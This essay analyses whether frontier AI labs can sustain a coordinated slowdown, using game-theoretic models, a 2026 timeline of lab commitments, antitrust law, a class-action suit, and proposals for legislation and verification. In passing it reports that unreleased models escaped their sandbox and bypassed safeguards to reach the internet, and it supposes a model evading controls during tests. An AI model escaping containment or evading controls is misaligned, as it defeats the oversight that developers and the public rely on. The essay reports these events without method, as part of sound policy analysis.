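OpenAI made the oldest and most generous of these promises in its 2018 Charter. It warned that the last stage before artificial general intelligence could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

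In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a lab with little enmity toward its rivals would behave this way. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals were safety-conscious and left the details to case-by-case agreements, so it's hard to say what would break the promise. There is no public record of OpenAI ever acting on it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, restated its aims eight years later in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) and left the promise out. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. That could describe a mutual slowdown, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to one.

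In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key developers, and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs didn't act quickly.

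No leading lab announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a new AI company, xAI, about four months later. Altman criticised the letter, but said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Outsiders can hardly tell a lab that is holding back from one that is between large training runs.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants labs to slow down but still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In September 2026, he argued that labs couldn't have used the time well because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world. He compared working on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In effect, his objection is that a delay in 2023 would barely have lowered the risk of a disaster, which is a separate concern from lost benefits or rivals.

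In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model could be and committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. These promises limited danger, but a lab could still go as fast as it liked if its safeguards kept up.

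### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The labs soon added exceptions. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it said it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, and said it would press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of its safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

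OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed and that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

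These clauses look like threats to retaliate, but they would be weak ones, because a lab that says it *may* respond, and only partly, leaves a reckless rival with much of its advantage. In the slowdown game in the last section, doubt about retaliation makes restraint harder to sustain. If a deviator expects permanent retaliation with probability $f$ and none otherwise, the critical discount factor is the original one divided by $f$. At a discount factor of 0.95, labs that care only about their private interests ($s = 0$) can't sustain restraint unless $f$ is at least 53 per cent. Labs that put a net value of 0.5 on the public effects of racing need at least 75 per cent.

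Anthropic was probably not trying to deter rivals. Its reasoning explains why a lab would loosen its safeguards once a rival had done so, whether or not expecting this response might have stopped the rival.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued in the new version of its policy that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Time, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

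This reasoning closely fits the slowdown game, where a lab gets its lowest private payoff by holding back while a rival races. It also relies on the belief behind benevolent preemption, that a lab's own racing is safer than its rivals'. The remaining exception makes sense too, because the leader can wait for a while without falling behind. But if every lab adopted the same rule, only the leader would ever have to wait, and perhaps no lab would admit to being the leader.

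### The July letter and OpenAI's pause

Five months later, Amodei and Kaplan were among 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Other signatories included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down but did not promise to use it.

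Their explanation matches the theory. Each company and country, they wrote, is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop alone. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

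OpenAI then slowed down on its own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré 2026) reported that OpenAI was also slowing the release of new models. Axios dates a training delay to September, after a model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This may be the same pause that Heath reported.

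This was real restraint, but OpenAI was reacting to an alarming incident in its own lab, not to anything a rival had done or promised. The restraint was also limited, since by 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model up to then.

That day, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had told staff at a meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Such a pause might be difficult to agree on, but it closely resembled the mutual slowdown in the models. Amodei published his essay the next day.

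### What the four leaders offered

Amodei, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, but they offered different things. The table combines Berkowitz's account with ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

| Leader | Offer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Outside evaluators with employee-like access to the company | None |
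| | Limits on the rate of AI progress | Other labs in democracies take part, with government support, and China does not overtake them |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Evaluators like Anthropic's, and no share offering in 2026 | None |
| | Agreement that labs need to pace the frontier | None stated |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Support for the direction of Amodei's plan | The details still need work |
| Musk (SpaceX, which owns xAI) | "Dario is right" | None stated |

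The firmest commitments were to admit evaluators, who can report how fast a lab is moving but don't slow it down. Amodei wanted an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but said this did not mean halting training. He argued that a *coordinated* slowdown would give labs time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. Mutual restraint appeals to rivals mainly because they keep their relative positions if they all slow down together.

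He also said American companies should slow by no more than their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. For an agreement with China, he suggested slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", which he thought would give up little strategic advantage. That makes sense given the cartel models, in which a small cut in output is much easier to sustain than a large one.

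Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared both companies to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture (rules that protect the companies that helped write them) or an election-season ploy.

The first joint document to follow was a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, not an agreement to slow down. President Trump and six AI companies signed it on 29 September (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

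### Releases and pace since September

The labs kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about eight weeks after Amodei's essay. OpenAI had moved to GPT-6.2 Astra by then or did so soon after. In November, Musk predicted that xAI's next major model, Grok 5, would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

The best outside evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from METR, an evaluator that Anthropic gave access to internal data. In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

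METR's findings show how much a lab would have to slow down just to return to its former pace. They don't show that Anthropic sped up after calling for a slowdown, because Amodei had already written in September that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, and the models available in October came from earlier work.

They also show how hard it would be for rivals to check on each other. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, but the same details would reassure a partner in a slowdown.

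Altman went further in public, telling a UN Security Council briefing in early November that developers should defer training models unless they could make an "extremely strong case" for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). This standard is demanding but vague, and a developer that judges its own case can usually conclude that the case is strong enough.

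### Anthropic's six-week delay

The clearest slowdown so far came on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the models' weights from theft and improve their alignment, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, which had delayed some launches.

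Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leaders. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would now wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He might extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

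Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial compared with a rival's lead, but small compared with the acceleration METR measured. If a lab now makes two weeks' worth of its old progress every week, it would still make 92 weeks' worth in a year with six weeks missing, 77 per cent more than it used to make in a full year. The total would be even higher because only pretraining stops during the delay.

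The 14-day wait is smaller still. METR reported in November that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows by about 9 per cent in 14 days, and by roughly 50 to 75 per cent in the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic wants its rivals to delay too but would wait whether or not they did. This may be because it is ahead. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first in November, and a leader can wait six weeks without necessarily losing the lead. The February policy allows for a delay in this situation.

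It could also be an opening move. In the last section's model of trust, a lab with only private interests should hold back at first if it sees even a moderate chance that its rival will do the same, and it gives up fairly little by holding back for six weeks to find out. The early signs were mixed. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass people. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models.

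### Benefits as a reason not to wait

The labs cite AI's benefits as a reason to keep going. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman listed faster scientific discovery, new businesses and help in finding treatments for diseases, and called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave three reasons why stopping or pausing would be undesirable as well as infeasible: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think AI could not be built safely.

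Amodei has personal experience of the harm that delay can do. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. The consumer weight in the models represents this kind of harm from late technology.

Yet he uses the benefits to argue only against stopping, not against slowing down. The two positions are compatible if he thinks the extra time makes AI much safer. By the break-even calculation in the last section, with a discount factor of 0.95, a two-year delay is worth the lost benefits if it lowers the chance of a permanent disaster by about 10 percentage points.

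This makes the labs look like firms that care about both consumers and harm. Such firms can be reliable partners only if they roughly agree on the danger, and the record doesn't show that the labs do. Amodei and Altman have each described the risks at length, but Musk's public support for the September plan consisted of three words.

### Conditions without penalties

Most of the promises about pace are conditional on others acting too. Amodei divided his plan into steps partly on this basis. Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own, but limits on progress needed the whole industry, and a global agreement needed China. The February change followed the same logic. The labs' actions have been less conditional than their promises, since both OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay went ahead without any commitment from a rival. But both were fairly short or limited, which suggests that labs will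 accept some caution on their own but want rivals to join them in anything that could endanger their position.

None of the leaders named a punishment for a lab that broke a shared slowdown. The closest are the clauses that let labs relax their safeguards, but these cover dangerous releases rather than speed. Sacks threatened embarrassment with his dare, but he opposed the plan.

Tacit agreements can work without announced punishments, but labs that are still releasing models at close to full speed have little room to punish a rival by speeding up. A lab that has just told the public that racing is dangerous would also find it awkward to threaten openly to race, which is the willingness effect in practice. These limits may help explain why Amodei has turned to legislation to make rivals comply.

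### Is Anthropic a safe AI company?

On 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Over 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

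The accusation is hard to dismiss because Anthropic concedes most of the facts. It told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, although it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On the day of its market debut, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, calling for a ban on AI that improves itself (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One of the speakers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the company over safety.

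In his November essay, Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like pressure to spread them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field, and that the company has made many mistakes. He also says it has often given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, for its mission.

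Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing on both safety and speed, and drawing rivals into both races. He believes its safety standards are "woefully inadequate", so he argues that getting rivals to copy those standards doesn't make up for getting them to go faster. He adds that a company in second place could still set an example. Amodei accepts that this would work to some extent, though less powerfully.

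The September statements give Amodei some support, since Altman said within days that OpenAI would match the commitment to embedded evaluators. But rivals copy a practice in this way only if it attracts staff or customers, or at least doesn't drive them away. Hosting evaluators does little to weaken a lab's position in the market. A long delay could weaken it a great deal, and recruits who want to work on the most capable models might well prefer a rival that didn't wait. The race to the top therefore seems better at spreading safeguards than at slowing labs down, and the critics' main complaint is about speed.

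### Profit, share offerings and China

Even the labs' most cautious acts have other possible explanations. Karpf (2026) pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A leader gains from any agreement that keeps rivals in their current positions. A reputation for caution can also be good for business, just as declaring concern for consumers can be profitable in the models of strategic responsibility.

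Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when trading opened after the announcement of the November delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since rumours about a breakthrough in defeating encryption were circulating at the same time. But if investors reward a delay, it is less of a sacrifice, and rivals learn less from it about how much the company is willing to give up.

OpenAI's motives are also hard to separate. Altman said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which looks like a costly choice. But when he raised the idea of a joint pause, demand for GPT-6 Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A lab that needs its chips to serve customers gives up less by training more slowly. Both companies also faced members of Congress who wanted to act against AI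 before the midterm elections, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

Fear of China discourages labs from slowing down. Anthropic argues in its policy writing that democracies must lead in developing AI, and that the United States should not squander its advantage. A lab that refuses to wait for this reason may be sincere, or it may be using China to justify doing what its shareholders want. The two kinds of lab would behave differently in the models, because a sincere lab should slow down once China does, whereas the other would look for a new reason not to.

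Only twelve weeks passed between the September statements and early December. Work on the models released in that time was probably well under way before anyone endorsed a slower pace, so their release is weak evidence of whether the leaders meant what they said. Anthropic's postponed training will begin in January at the earliest, and outsiders will see how its rivals used the six weeks only when their next models appear.

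## Antitrust law, verification and legislation as supports for a slowdown

Labs could show each other their training plans, so that each would know how its rivals were using those six weeks before the next models came out. They could also agree on a pace and set a penalty for exceeding it. Each step would make a mutual slowdown easier to keep, but together they look very much like a cartel. The Justice Department sued the Ivy League universities for comparing their financial aid offers every spring, a practice that had kept cheating on their agreement rare.

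Holding back without an explicit agreement carries less legal risk but is harder to sustain, so labs that want to slow down need either permission to coordinate or someone outside the industry to help enforce the slowdown.

### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, but not rivals behaving alike. A lab might slow down because it expects others to follow, and speed up again if they don't. Economists would call this tacit collusion, but US courts generally allow it if each firm decides for itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a complaint that regional phone companies had conspired not to compete, because the plaintiffs had described little more than parallel conduct. A complaint must include facts suggesting an agreement, such as messages between the firms or behaviour that would make no sense for a firm acting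 alone.

Under antitrust law, firms can make an agreement without signing anything or meeting in secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager wrote to eight film distributors asking them all to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. Each letter listed all eight recipients. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement without proof that the distributors had discussed the request, because each knew that the others had received it and they largely complied.

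A public essay addressed to rival labs could serve the same function as that letter. But an essay that asks for government action is also political speech, and US law lets competitors lobby together, even for rules that would limit competition between them.

If plaintiffs prove an agreement, the court decides how closely to examine its effects. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning the court condemns them without asking whether they did any good. For most others, the court applies the rule of reason. The plaintiffs must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants can then argue that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiffs can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefits.

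Safety is a weak defence under either test. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in a particular industry should ask Congress for an exception. MIT did better in the financial aid case, where the appeals court wanted its social aims considered. This was partly because MIT could argue that the arrangement also widened students' choices. Labs would find it harder to argue that slower progress improves competition.

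### The lawsuit against four labs

On 18 September 2026, six days after the four leaders endorsed a slower pace, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for any of the four services, and they are asking for an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they prove).

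The plaintiffs allege that the labs agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other leaders' replies were the acceptance. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that they also describe less public coordination. They cite the July letter on pacing AI research, a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since July, and a remark on 15 September by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together for several weeks.

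According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs cite as proof that the labs knew they were coordinating. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver, and the plaintiffs cite this as proof that the labs meant to go ahead anyway.

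The alleged harm is unusual because no price went up. The plaintiffs argue that a subscription buys ongoing improvements as well as today's AI model, so subscribers who pay the same fee for slower progress suffer a "quality-adjusted overcharge". This harm is close to the lost consumer surplus in the economic models of collusion, and a lab that cared a great deal about its users would have to agree that delay leaves them somewhat worse off.

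The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which labs "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object if a lab slows down by itself, and they don't claim that the labs' safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, believes AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

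The claim has two weak points. None of the leaders named a pace, a start date or a penalty, so a court could conclude that they shared an aim without agreeing to do anything. The plaintiffs also concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected any product, and the labs have released stronger models since. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to learn what the working group's members discussed, the group may matter more than the public statements.

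Labs can defend themselves against an antitrust suit by showing that they never settled on terms or that they kept racing. Either defense would also weaken the slowdown, because a rival would conclude that it had no reason to hold back.

By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. The court had not certified a class, so the four plaintiffs did not yet represent anyone else. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the other companies' responses on 15 October. The first case conference is set for 23 December.

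### What the threat of damages does

A lawsuit can undermine restraint even if it never succeeds. In the slowdown game from the section on AI labs, suppose that each lab expects to lose $a$ in damages and legal costs for every period in which the labs hold back together. A lab that deviates stops adding to its bill. The cost works just like the progress of an outsider that never joins the agreement, so the critical discount factor is

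$$\delta^* = \frac{2+s+a}{4-s},$$

where $s$ is again the net public benefit of a lab's racing, as the labs count it. With the earlier effective discount factor of 0.665 for a race that may end, labs with an $s$ of 0 can again tolerate a cost of up to 0.66 per period. At $s = 0.3$ they can tolerate only 0.16, and at $s = -0.5$ about 1.5. The labs that value AI's benefits most are therefore the first to give up when they face legal risk.

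In the linear cartel example with four firms that care only about profit, a full cartel raises joint profit by 0.09 per period and overcharges customers by 0.15. Treble damages would be 0.45, five times the gain, so the cartel stops being worthwhile once its members think the chance of paying them is more than one in five. Deterring the cartel is good when the restraint only raises prices. But damages are based on the overcharge, so they don't shrink if the same restraint also makes everyone else safer.

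### Should Congress grant an exemption?

The labs' case for an antitrust exemption follows from the problem they described in July. If no lab will slow down alone, and the law stops them from slowing down together, competition will push them all to go faster than any of them thinks safe. Amodei asked only that the government mediate the talks or at least allow them, with a waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations. He did not think officials had to take part.

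The request has since become broader, or at least looks broader to outsiders. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building barriers that keep competitors out. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the centre-left magazine Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government provides better leadership. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

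The sceptics have some historical support. In 1933, hoping to end the Depression, Congress passed a law that let American industries write their own codes of fair competition, exempt from antitrust rules. Many used the codes to keep prices up. The Supreme Court struck down the 1933 law in 1935, and the economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian later blamed the codes and related policies for much of the slow recovery.

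But an exemption doesn't have to be that loose. In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. Officials had to supervise the meetings, and firms that followed the approved plan had a defence against antitrust suits. A similar waiver would give labs less freedom than Amodei suggested but would address much of the suspicion.

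Existing law reduces the antitrust risk of some cooperation between labs. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and members who notify the government face single rather than treble damages. Labs could use the Act to study alignment together, but it doesn't help them slow down because it generally excludes agreements to do less research outside the venture.

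An antitrust exemption would lower $a$ to zero but change nothing else in the game, so labs that would rather race would not use it.

### Lessons from agreements on greener products

Firms that want to agree on greener products have already made a similar request to competition authorities. Schinkel and Spiegel's *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?* (2017) finds that firms invest less in sustainability if they agree on the investment itself, and more if they agree on output or prices. The model by Schinkel and Treuren, discussed in connection with the German carmakers, gives the same results. In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, consumers lose from an agreement on investment but sometimes gain from one on output or prices.

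A simplified version shows why an agreement on investment backfires. Suppose that buyers will pay $v_1$ extra for firm 1's product if it has quality $v_1$, and that quality costs the firm $3v_1^2/2$. The firms then compete in quantities as in the linear example, so firm 1 sells

$$q_1 = \frac{1+2v_1-v_2}{3}$$

and earns $q_1^2$ before paying for quality. Better quality at one firm takes sales from the other. Each firm acting alone ignores this loss and chooses a quality of 4/23, or 0.17. If they choose quality together, they take it into account and settle on 2/25, or 0.08. The agreement more than halves quality, and consumer surplus falls by about 15 per cent.

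For AI labs, the lesson depends on what "quality" means. If it means safety that customers will pay for, such as a model that doesn't leak their data, labs should compete on it, and an agreement could well make products less safe. Customers pay little for a lower risk of global catastrophe, so competition provides little of that kind of safety and an agreement has less of it to reduce. If quality means capability, the fall in quality is the slowdown that the agreement's supporters want, and it is also what the subscribers in *Buist* are suing over.

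The result for agreements on prices suggests that an antitrust exemption meant to slow AI progress should not let labs fix prices. Labs that could do so would earn more from each customer they won with a better model, so they might race harder to build one.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors set out when an agreement with sustainability aims is lawful. If the agreement restricts competition, the firms must prove that it brings real benefits, that the restriction is necessary, that consumers get a fair share of the benefits, and that some competition remains. Consumers must be no worse off overall. Benefits to society can count only if the people who gain overlap substantially with the consumers who are harmed.

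AI safety is not an obvious fit for guidelines written mainly with environmental and social goals in mind, but their test is useful. The overlap condition might not be a serious obstacle, because so many people use AI that a lower risk of catastrophe would benefit most users. By the earlier break-even calculation, a one-year delay leaves users no worse off if it lowers the chance of permanently losing AI's benefits by about 5 percentage points, or by less if the disaster would also kill them. Proving such a benefit would be harder than meeting the overlap condition, because the Commission wants benefits that are concrete and verifiable, and the labs would have to defend an estimate of the risk reduction on which experts disagree enormously.

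The guidelines also allow firms to agree to do what is needed to comply with precise requirements in a binding international treaty. If governments agreed on a limit in such a treaty, labs could coordinate on meeting it without having to prove that the limit was worthwhile.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose a slowdown that begins only when a model fails its developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer then pauses certain work, and the other developers are told so they can pause related work too. They study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

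The scheme could take four forms: developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, they agree in advance to pause together, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails, or the law requires them to test and pause. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but see antitrust law as a major obstacle. The second form is an explicit agreement between competitors, and in the third, an auditor that tells them all to stop could look like the cinema manager who sent the eight letters.

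The scheme gives labs a stronger reason to report failed tests. In the slowdown game, if a lab hides a failed test, both labs keep racing and it gets $1+2s$. If it reports the failure and pauses alone, it gets $s$, so it will report only if $s$ is below −1. If its report makes both labs pause, it gets 3, so it will report whenever $s$ is below 1. Even a lab that mildly favours racing may therefore be willing to disclose a danger if its rival will pause too.

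A failed test may also lower a lab's $s$, for example from its usual 0.5 to −0.5 after the lab watches its own model evade controls. Labs that value AI's benefits give up less under an agreement that applies only after such failures, because they forgo those benefits only when they can see a reason to. But the agreement relies on tests finding the danger in time, and a lab that has reported a failure could continue in secret while its rivals wait.

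### Faster detection and fines

Verification addresses that secret work by shortening the time during which a lab can gain from cheating. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that AI chips could save occasional snapshots of the models they train, which inspectors could later use to check whether a company had kept to the rules. An independent inspector could report only whether a lab was complying, and withhold technical details that could speed up rivals and business plans that could help them fix prices.

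Penalties work on the gain from cheating. If a deviator pays a fine $F$ once, the critical discount factor in the slowdown game becomes

$$\delta^* = \frac{2+s-F}{4-s-F}.$$

Labs could agree on such a fine by contract, for example by each leaving a deposit with a neutral party. However, a court would be unlikely to enforce a contract that broke antitrust law.

A legal fine is different because it applies in every period to any lab that races, whether or not it ever agreed to stop. If the fine is above $2+s$, holding back is each lab's best choice regardless of what its rival does, so the slowdown no longer depends on retaliation or the discount factor.

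| Net public benefit of racing, $s$ | Critical discount factor, no fine | Critical discount factor, agreed one-off fine of 1 | Longest a deviation can go unanswered | Legal fine per period that is enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 21 periods | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 13 periods | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 6 periods | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 2 periods | 2.8 |
| 1.2 | no agreement | no agreement | no agreement | 3.2 |

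(The fourth column assumes no fine, a discount factor of 0.95 and a race that doesn't end.)

In the bottom row, where $s$ is 1.2, labs would rather race together than hold back together, so they won't agree to a slowdown, however quickly inspectors could catch a cheat. Only a legal fine stops them from racing, and it has to be higher than for labs that care less about AI's benefits. The fine also has to rise if inspectors can miss a racing lab, and it has to double if they catch one only half the time.

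A medium-sized legal fine can make a slowdown harder to sustain. When the fine is between $1+s$ and $2+s$, a lab still gains by racing while its rival holds back, but no longer gains by racing in response to a rival that races. At $s = 0$, for example, a fine of 1.5 still leaves a gain of 0.5 from racing first, but removes the threat of retaliation that deterred it. The same problem arises when labs are too fearful to retaliate. A smaller fine would leave the threat in place, and a larger one would make the threat unnecessary because racing first would no longer pay off.

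Fines also do little to deter a lab that expects to win the race outright, since it may be too rich or powerful to care by the time it is fined. A regulator would have to stop such a lab's training before it started.

### Amodei's plan for legislation

The law Amodei proposed in November combines several of these supports. It would require frontier labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators, and it would let the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

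The parts depend on each other. A lab can use a new model internally without outsiders noticing, so the waiting period would be hard to enforce without evaluators on the premises. Evaluators can only report what they find unless someone has the power to act on it. Most of the antitrust problem would disappear because the labs would be obeying a law rather than following an agreement among themselves.

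The wait would matter more as progress sped up. If a lab takes six months to get from one model to the next, adding a wait of two to three months would make new generations arrive 25 to 33 per cent less often. If AI research assistants cut the six months to two, the same wait would make them arrive 50 to 60 per cent less often. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. A lab could also try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of which counted as a much stronger model.

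David Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, a charge that is plausible in theory. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a leading firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Large labs can afford risk assessments and evaluators more easily than small ones, and a waiting period that applies to everyone helps the leader keep its lead.

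But the parts of the plan affect competition differently. A fixed cost for every AI developer would protect the largest labs. A wait that begins only when a lab builds a much stronger model would first delay whoever is ahead, and rivals could use the time to catch up if their own models didn't trigger it. Whether Sacks's objection holds depends on which companies the law covers, who decides what counts as risky, and whether a newcomer could meet the requirements. The objection is a better reason to write these terms carefully than to have no law. It would apply more strongly to an exemption, because the labs would then set the terms themselves.

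### Supports that need willing labs

An antitrust exemption, agreements to pause and mutual inspection all help labs that already want to slow down together, but they don't restrain labs that would rather race because they value AI's benefits so highly. A legal limit with a large enough penalty restrains both kinds, at least where the enforcing government can reach them.

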